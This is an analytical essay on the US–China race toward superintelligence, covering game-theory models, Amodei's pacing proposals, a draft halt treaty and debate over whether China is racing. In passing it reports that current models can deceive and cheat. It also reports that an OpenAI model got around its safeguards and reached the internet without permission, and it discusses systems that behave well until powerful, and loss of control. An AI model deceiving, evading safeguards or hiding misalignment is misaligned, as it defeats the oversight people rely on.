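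Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe must be before self-interest favours a pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. On their scale, winning safely is worth 1 and, in a winner-takes-all race, losing safely is worth 0. If two evenly matched states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, a mutual pause is stable under their formulas when a catastrophe is worth about −1.6 or less. At −8.9, each state should pause even if the other races. If one state is well ahead, it may want to pause while the other sees a chance to overtake.

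The −8.9 figure is less encouraging than it seems, because a state that "pauses" in this model is still in the race. In the evenly matched case, it has an 18% chance of winning even if its rival races. Two of Roussel's co-authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt. But other models with different assumptions give a similar pattern. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, players race when the risk is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either when it is in between. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) finds that adding existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

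All these models assume that players weigh the risk and respond sensibly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this assumption by having people play a repeated race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move also gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

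The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. The best predictor of people's choices was whether their opponent had just chosen the unsafe move. There was weaker evidence that falling behind made people less careful, as the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices.

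These patterns came from an exploratory analysis of 338 people, after the main predictions had failed. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the players had no reason to fear a shared disaster. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that leaders would calmly recalculate as p rose. Leaders might respond mainly to what the other side had just done.

### Losing, fighting and losing control

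Rendall and colleagues see three dangers for the United States in racing: it could lose, it could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. Losing is a danger because at most one country can win. Whether China is racing is disputed, but an American sprint could prompt it to start.

Most of the ways a race could start a war don't require superintelligence. AI speeds up warfare, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, so a nuclear power might let a machine make part of the decision to launch. Several governments have promised not to do this. But the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and a state that was falling behind might want something similar. An AI adviser could also miss something a person would notice, or an enemy could trick it.

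Countries could also misjudge each other's strength. Governments can use satellites to count missiles and aircraft, but they can't measure AI capability that way, and tests of it are often unreliable. Two governments could each enter a war expecting to win, and one of them might not know that hackers had already broken into its systems. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents papers on whether the greater danger comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. The period before AGI may be worse for this kind of mistake, because each side would have to guess how close the other was to building it.

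The link to nuclear war is strongest if AI threatens a country's ability to strike back. Nuclear powers deter one another because each could retaliate after an attack. AI might undermine that ability by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by greatly improving missile defences. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods, even ones devised by a superintelligence. But a government that feared, even wrongly, that it would lose its weapons might use them early in a crisis.

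A country might also attack to stop its rival from building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this, because leaders may dismiss the technology as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over activity that looks harmless. An attack would be more likely if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Governments have accepted terrible risks before when they thought the balance of power was about to shift. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. Taiwan adds to the risk because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States could already go to war over its status.

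A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, as RAND's study of extinction found. The risk of such a war is therefore a strong argument against racing but only weak support for the claim that human extinction is at stake. That risk doesn't depend on misalignment, so it would remain even if superintelligence were easy to control.

Losing control of AI is the danger most closely tied to extinction. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing leaves less time for alignment research and draws money and people away from it. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for the two countries to cooperate on safety. Even governments that want to be careful will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone. The more projects there are, the more likely it is that one will badly underestimate the danger. A 2020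 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to people who want the United States to build superintelligence in a crash programme like the one that produced the atomic bomb. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both points for the sake of argument, then try to show that these assumptions make racing a terrible idea.

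If superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has reason to attack before the United States builds it. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if China didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, didn't know how close the United States was, or expected to win the race itself. If China didn't understand, there would be no need to race against it. Hiding a project of that size would be very difficult. And if China expected to win, the race would have to be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

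Better security wouldn't solve the problem. Stopping Chinese spies from stealing the American AI would prevent theft from erasing the US lead, but it would also give China a stronger reason to attack.

If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because it would be able to defeat any army. Such AI would probably have to improve very quickly, since slow progress would let other countries keep up. Ord also warns that safety research might fall behind progress that fast.

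Even complete control over the AI wouldn't necessarily protect American democracy, because whoever commanded an AI that could overpower China could also use it to overpower Congress and the courts. Katzke and Futerman think that this would make a coup much easier, and that the public would have little chance to prevent one if the programme were run quickly and in secret.

They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The two-state example becomes a trust dilemma when p is above 0.4. They suggest that a non-negligible chance of these disasters is enough to put the countries in that position, but in the example p = 0.1 is not enough. Both states then prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each still does best by racing while the other holds back. The case is stronger when the dangers are combined. If racing carried a 25% chance of a ruinous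 war and then a 25% chance of losing control, it would end in disaster about 44% of the time, which is enough for a trust dilemma if a state considers the war as bad as extinction.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows why a government that fears losing control of AI might still race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If it considers all these outcomes equally bad, it will build, because that carries the lower risk, even though it endangers everyone. An agreement with inspections could change that choice, even if the inspections were imperfect. If they reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5%, holding back would become the safer option.

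The Manhattan trap applies only to governments that accept both assumptions. A government that expects ordinary economic and military advantages from AI can want to lead without believing in decisive dominance, and its rivals would have much less reason to attack it. Such a government could still build dangerous AI by accident, but the case for that risk rests on the general argument about cutting corners, which is separate from the Manhattan trap.

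### What the models leave out

Safety and speed conflict less than most of these models assume. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the Armstrong model, pointed out that developers need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. No company wants to sell an agent that attacks other companies, so competition rewards some kinds of safety work. But customers punish only the failures they can see. A misaligned system that behaved well until it had enough power would sell as well as an aligned one, so a company that spent a year checking for misalignment would still fall behind its competitors.

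Some people think faster progress could be safer, and Grace lists several of their reasons without endorsing them. One is that safety research may be most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have similar systems to study. On this view, the best plan might be to get close quickly and then stop, but a close race discourages stopping.

The models also treat a state as a single person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and point out that an American president's party has to think about the next election. A decision to race could bring investment and jobs before the vote, while the danger might come years later. Some people also stand to gain more than others. Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people but could matter a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame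 and fortune. People with influence over the decision may therefore gain from a race that is bad for their country.

A model with only two states also leaves out competition between companies within each country. Coxon's complaint was about two firms in San Francisco, which would still be rivals if China had no AI industry. In the version of the Armstrong model where nobody knows anyone's capability, cutting the number of competitors from five to four, with the same enmity, lowers the chance of disaster only from 70% to about 63%, so an agreement that removed one Chinese competitor but left four American ones racing might reduce the risk only slightly.

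Fudenberg and Koh show that companies could restrain themselves without government help if the risk were high enough. However, the companies in their model care only about their own profits. To such a company, a disaster that kills everyone is no worse than one that merely puts it out of business, so it will keep racing at levels of risk that the public would not accept.

A government could slow all the companies in its own country at once by requiring the same precautions from each. Rivalry between states may matter most because it discourages governments from doing this, even if companies put more direct pressure on one another. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already argue that rules would make the United States lose ground to its competitors. As long as that argument succeeds, fear of China also helps keep American companies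 racing one another.

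## Whether to keep a lead over China or agree to slow down

Some of the people who most fear losing control of AI also want the United States to stay ahead of China. They think a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful, and that a Chinese victory would be a disaster in its own right. Others share this fear but conclude that the two countries must agree to slow down or stop, because no realistic lead would give researchers enough time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has tried to combine the two positions.

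### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to take over AI research within a few years and thinks the period just after that will be the most dangerous. If American developers then found a flaw in their alignment methods that took six months to fix, and China was only two months behind, they would lose first place by stopping to fix it. With a two-year lead, they could stop and still be 18 months ahead, which Aschenbrenner describes as cashing in part of the lead.

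He also expects superintelligence to decide wars. He compares a lead of a few years to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with better technology destroyed much of the Iraqi army and lost a few hundred of its own soldiers. He thinks a treaty would be too easy to break, since a country that cheated might gain a decisive strategic advantage within months. He would rather the United States build an unmistakable lead first, and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for restraint. He wants much better security at American AI companies, because a lead disappears if spies can copy the models.

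Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In the first, the United States has stopped China from getting advanced American chips and copying American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the second, Chinese companies are only a few months behind. They use smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Chinese state uses their AI for automated repression at home and for hacking abroad.

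Anthropic argues that a close race would make companies and governments less careful. It also expects China to negotiate more seriously about safety if the United States is far ahead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions, because Chinese companies are its competitors and stricter chip controls would hold them back. But the claim about close races has some independent support. In the Armstrong model, a leader that knows the size of its lead takes fewer risks as that lead grows.

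The other half of the case concerns what China would do if it won. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Anthropic fears governments that no longer need people to enforce their rule. It worries mostly about the Chinese Communist Party, which already uses facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei as warning that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and that if they didn't, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

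If machines kept such a dictatorship in power forever, it might count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even though people would survive. So someone can care most about existential risk and still want to beat China.

### Whether a lead would buy safety

A lead gives researchers more time only if developers pause to use it. In Anthropic's first scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so developers can't be using much of it for caution. Anthropic says the lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI, but neither scenario includes an AI that escapes control.

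The lead also belongs to the country as a whole, but each company decides how fast it goes. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's observation that each American lab is usually at most a few months ahead of the next, and that China is seldom more than six to twelve months behind them. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI might overtake it even if no Chinese company did. A law could make every American company stop at once. A single national project, which Aschenbrenner expected the government to set up, could do the same, but it would bring the danger of a coup that Katzke and Futerman describe.

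A bigger lead may also be more dangerous to hold. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Anthropic hopes that China would negotiate if it were behind, and that could be right, because a country that can't win has a reason to seek a deal. But it also has a reason to attack before the gap grows. Which reason is stronger probably depends on whether China expects the United States to use its lead with restraint, and calls for American dominance don't encourage that expectation.

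Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that racing isn't in any country's interest, even judged selfishly, largely because of the dangers of war and lost control that they describe with Rendall. They also doubt that winning would let a country dominate the losers completely. If they are right about that, the United States has less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing.

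Bauschard asks what exactly a country would be leading in. China could put AI into more factories while the United States had the better models, and building drones takes minerals, engineers and supply chains as well as AI. He thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, such as by letting it break into weapons that the other side can't defend. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would soon be better than people at designing factories and weapons too. If so, the danger of losing control would also be greater, because an AI that could remove all those bottlenecks for its owner could also remove them for itself.

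Bauschard says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape control but treating it as an obedient tool of governments when he writes about China. This isn't quite fair, since Amodei allows that either could happen in China. Amodei's confidence in American companies is harder to defend. He writes that they are "carefully preventing" alignment risks, but METR attributed the low present risk from his own company's models mainly to their limited capabilities.

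### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei does think American companies need to slow down. On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons for doing it now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

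He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would have learned little from the models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two of such work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

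He proposed three steps, which countries and companies needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Some forms of cooperation would need government support because they are legally difficult.
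3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Amodei put a limit on the second step. As Bauschard summarises it, American companies would slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones. This leaves the plan short of time, because Amodei wants an extra year or two but estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. The rest of the time has to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down as well. Amodei hopes for both, and wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

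In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He set out five principles for an American law and listed steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

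| Principle | What the law would do | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | Published risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Require outside tests, and let the government block a release or internal use | Agreed to an assessment by METR |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access like an employee's | Started working with them |
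| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones | Adopted a wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | Block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and paused general releases of new frontier models |

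The speed limit is the newest idea. During Anthropic's 14 days, staff can use a new model for safety and security work but not for research that makes later models more capable. This gives them a little time to find out whether the model is misaligned before they use it to help build its successor.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 14-day delay in pretraining with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the gap to commercial pressure. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month. But it used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, and Parekh reports that it is moving over 100 more technical staff to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

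OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that going slower puts them at a disadvantage against competitors. Amodei wants a law for that reason, though President Trump has resisted a slowdown.

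### How much time pacing would buy

Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how long each measure would delay two milestones: the full automation of AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
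|---|---|---|
| Waiting 60 to 90 days after each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting 14 days after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimates the effect of the six-week pretraining delay at only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. All these figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Even the longest delay is less than half the one-year minimum Amodei hopes for.

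Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and he doesn't believe the American lead is anywhere near long enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Like Amodei, then, he would race if he had to, but they disagree about what to try first and how much time alignment needs.

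AI might shorten that time by doing much of the alignment research itself. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says this would help a lot, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but that AIs doing the research would still need time at each stage before anyone built the next, more capable system. Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are more doubtful, because they think an AI capable enough to solve alignment may already be dangerous.

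Several writers think the United States can slow down, at least modestly, without losing its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the country's real advantage is its computing power for AI, about nine times China's, rather than its research lead of a few months. Even if China matched the best American model, the United States could run far more copies of it. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold advantage and estimates that concrete safety demands would cost only 1% or 2%.

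Slower American progress might slow China too. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close largely by copying American models and using American chips. If that is right, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. *America First* makes a similar argument about open models, which anyone can download, but admits that the argument is speculative.

These arguments justify a waiting period much better than a long halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

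Companies could also evade a waiting period. Amodei's rule would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make many small improvements and argue that none of them was significant. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement. Embedded evaluators might notice this, much as supervisors stationed inside banks can notice a breach that outsiders would miss. But they would have to judge how capable each model was, and nobody has proposed terms on which China would be likely to accept American evaluators inside its labs.

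### A treaty to stop

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it and be the first members of its governing council. It would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and the world had strong protection against misuse.

The draft sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer can use to train a model:

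| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit is about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models and building specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars, but nobody could train a new general model at the scale already common in 2025. Scher's team prefers a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

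The treaty would work mainly by controlling chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a small number of manufacturers. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, spying and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the chips, and later might rely on tamper-resistant devices built into them.

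The number 16 makes sense on rough arithmetic. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training. Sixteen of them would take around two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden group of chips couldn't quickly produce a banned model. But they would pass the lower limit in just over a week, so the rule on approval would be much easier to break. A government with several thousand hidden chips could break both rules.

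Distrust would do the most damage here. Washington and Beijing would each assume that the other was hiding chips, so the draft lets each country use its own intelligence services to check on the other. A country could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and training AI on the chips it already has. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which could force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI.

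If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members would first restrict its supply of chips. They could then impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take other action to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The draft admits that it can't predict how well this would work. Leaders who suspected a secret project would have to decide whether to stay in the treaty and risk losing the race, or leave and build superintelligence themselves.

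The treaty would also have drawbacks even if everyone obeyed it. Scher and colleagues list the loss of medical and economic benefits, the end of the American lead, the risk of leaking secrets to inspectors and the chance that governments would abuse their new powers. They think uncontrolled development is a greater threat to freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

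### When AI needs less hardware

Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on chips or operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model trained at the legal maximum would match one trained today with a hundred times as many operations. Sixteen hidden chips would need two years to reach the limit today, but after two years of progress they could train an equally capable model in less than three months. Eventually people could train dangerous AI on home computers, which governments may have no acceptable way to monitor.

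The draft treaty therefore bans research into more capable general AI as well as large training runs. Its authors dislike this but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, spying and rewards for whistleblowers. Even so, ideas are much harder to inspect than data centres. A single breakthrough can also undo years of planning. The Transformer, for example, saved as much computing power as about two years of ordinary progress.

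AI that does research makes this even harder. Scher's team wanted the halt to begin before AI could substantially automate its own development, because governments would otherwise have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. They published the draft in 2025. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reports. A treaty signed now might have to control how people use existing models, which would be far more intrusive than the draft treaty.

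The same trend threatens the strategy of keeping a lead. If algorithms improve threefold each year, having nine times as much computing power is equivalent to only about two years of progress, so China could offset much of the American advantage by finding or stealing better methods. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms takes experiments that need a lot of computing power, so the country with more chips should find them first. That is plausible, but by Anthropic's own account its rivals don't have to find the methods themselves. Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy American models, and US prosecutors have charged people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China.

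Amodei's waiting period partly addresses this problem because it delays the newest AI systems, which might otherwise find the better algorithms. But human researchers and older models could still find them, and the waiting period offers no protection against a secret foreign project.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed another way to restrain a rival, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run and escalate to physical attacks on power stations or data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain by trying to dominate the others, even without a formal agreement.

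The three think that large AI projects are already vulnerable enough for this kind of deterrence to work. They want states to make it safer by saying clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities. The approach appeals to people who distrust treaties because it relies on a state's ability to spy on its rival and hurt it, not on the rival's good faith.

Timing makes deterrence by sabotage less stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked and then retaliate, but a saboteur has to act before superintelligence exists, relying on spies who may not know how close the rival is. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford objects that AI progress has no line as clear as a missile launch. A government could attack too early and start a war over a harmless project, or attack too late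 to achieve anything. Rendall and colleagues' doubt that one nuclear power would bomb another's data centres also applies, because the threat deters only if the rival believes it.

More efficient algorithms make sabotage harder. Saboteurs can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but they might never find a small one in an ordinary office building. Copies of a finished model could also survive the destruction of the computers that trained it. A successful cyberattack would usually delay the rival by months, after which it could start again with better defences.

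Sabotage might work better as a way to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one. The draft treaty sets a specific limit, 10²⁴ operations, and provides inspectors to report violations, so an attack would be less likely to result from a misunderstanding. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who prefer cooperation, also do not rule out carefully designed deterrence. But a treaty that depends on the threat of attack still carries some risk of war.

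### Weighing extinction against Chinese dominance

Two officials can agree on the risks and still choose opposite policies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing carries a 20% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 20% chance that the rival dominates. Slowing down lowers the chance of extinction to 10%, but raises the chance that the rival dominates if humanity survives to 40%.

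| Outcome | Racing | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 10% |
| Humanity survives and the rival dominates | 0.8 × 20% = 16% | 0.9 × 40% = 36% |
| Humanity survives and the rival doesn't dominate | 64% | 54% |

Racing gives the better chance of avoiding both disasters, but one disaster may be much worse than the other, so the choice also depends on how bad each would be. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 1 and the rival's dominance as a loss of v. The expected loss is then 0.20 + 0.16v for racing and 0.10 + 0.36v for slowing down. The two are equal when v is 0.5. An official who thinks the rival's dominance is less than half as bad as extinction should therefore slow down, and one who thinks it is more than half as bad should race.

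The break-even point moves a long way when the other numbers change:

| Change to the example | Slowing down is better if v is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Slowing down reduces extinction only to 18% | 0.12 |
| Slowing down doesn't make the rival's dominance more likely among surviving outcomes | 5 |
| Racing gives a 95% chance of extinction | 2.4 |

The two camps disagree about almost every number here. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance of extinction from racing near 95% or above, and at that level even someone who considered Chinese dominance twice as bad as extinction should slow down. Aschenbrenner disputes the first row of the original example in the opposite direction. If a long lead gave researchers time to solve alignment, racing to get that lead might not raise the chance of extinction at all, and racing would then be better for any v above zero. His argument fails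 if the United States uses the lead to go faster.

They also disagree about how much slowing down would help China. Amodei's rule of slowing by no more than the lead assumes that China would overtake a country that slowed by more. Parrack's figure of a ninefold advantage suggests that slowing modestly would help China little. A treaty that inspectors could enforce might not change the balance, as in the third row, but if China signed it and secretly broke it, the chance of Chinese dominance could rise well above 40%.

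The value of v is partly a moral question. Someone who cares mainly about staying alive and expects life under Chinese dominance to resemble life in China today might put it at 0.1. Someone who expects a permanent dictatorship enforced by machines might put it close to 1, and a few people would consider that future worse than extinction. The value of v also depends on how long the dominance would last, because people have overthrown many dictatorships but can't reverse an extinction. Officials in Beijing can make the same calculation about American dominance, and if both governments set v above 0.5, both will race.

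The example leaves out some important outcomes. A race could end in a nuclear war that people survived, which would count against racing. Slowing down would delay medical treatments, and people would die waiting for them. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, gives these deaths a lot of weight. He favors a limited kind of pacing, betting that a short delay would remove much of the risk while sacrificing little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei underestimates the problem. He doubts that careful management and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence, though he agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

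A government that can't decide between these estimates could still try to improve its options. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action", under which the United States would invest now in AI safety, in monitoring AI progress at home and abroad, and in technology to verify possible agreements. Reliable verification could move a government from the first row of the table above to the third, where the break-even point is ten times higher, so it is worth funding even for a country that would currently choose to race.

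## Whether China is racing, and how it answers the warnings

Americans who argue for speed usually assume that China is racing. Whether that is true depends on what "racing" means, and people who disagree about it often mean different things. China could compete in AI without its government trying to build superintelligence. A government could also want superintelligence, perhaps to speed up medicine and industry, without planning to use it to dominate other countries.

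China is certainly competing in AI. In 2017 its government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and its companies now sell models that come close to the best American ones. There is much less evidence that the government is trying to build superintelligence, and even less that it hopes to use superintelligence to dominate the world permanently.

These distinctions matter more for policy than for the danger. A Chinese company that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone, whether or not Beijing had wanted to build it. But if American leaders cut corners on safety to beat a crash programme that doesn't exist, they take a large risk for very little benefit.

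### The race as an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has worried for years that talk of a race could help start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation instead. His more recent chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, is about the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

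That claim is narrower than the chapter's title suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes that China is pursuing an indefinite advantage through AI, but he doesn't deny that it competes in AI. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he also accepts that AI might one day let a leading country keep its advantage indefinitely.

One of his co-authors lays out much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to put AI to use across the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population, and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which gave one country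 permanent control over the others. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its goals five years from now.

The Chinese government's actions are better evidence of whether China is racing than its written statements. A state that wanted to build superintelligence quickly would probably gather its best chips into one project, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to do that. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

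The best-known proposal for a crash programme came from an American body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Katzke and Futerman observed soon afterwards that this way of thinking was spreading but had so far had little influence on military or industrial policy. Most people in Washington still wanted a general technological lead. The recommendation is good evidence of what some American advisers wanted, but it doesn't show that China had a programme of its own.

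Sam Altman had made the same comparison in 2017, when he told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer repeats the story from the New Yorker and gives many similar examples, based on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that regulation could let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every proposal.

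Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tight controls on chip exports so that China can't catch up, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. This is some reason to be suspicious of the argument, but companies can also profit from a true story. The study is therefore better evidence of why the story spread than of what Beijing is doing.

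The evidence also comes from fewer independent sources than it seems. The Transformer article draws on a study by the same author, and Rendall and colleagues cite both that study and Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter. But the article criticises groups that share a funder with Transformer, so its author wasn't simply pleasing the publication's funders.

### What Chinese companies want and what they can build

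The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines* lists Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence, but the headline it cites describes the company's main objective as AGI. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is less dramatic than the English term.

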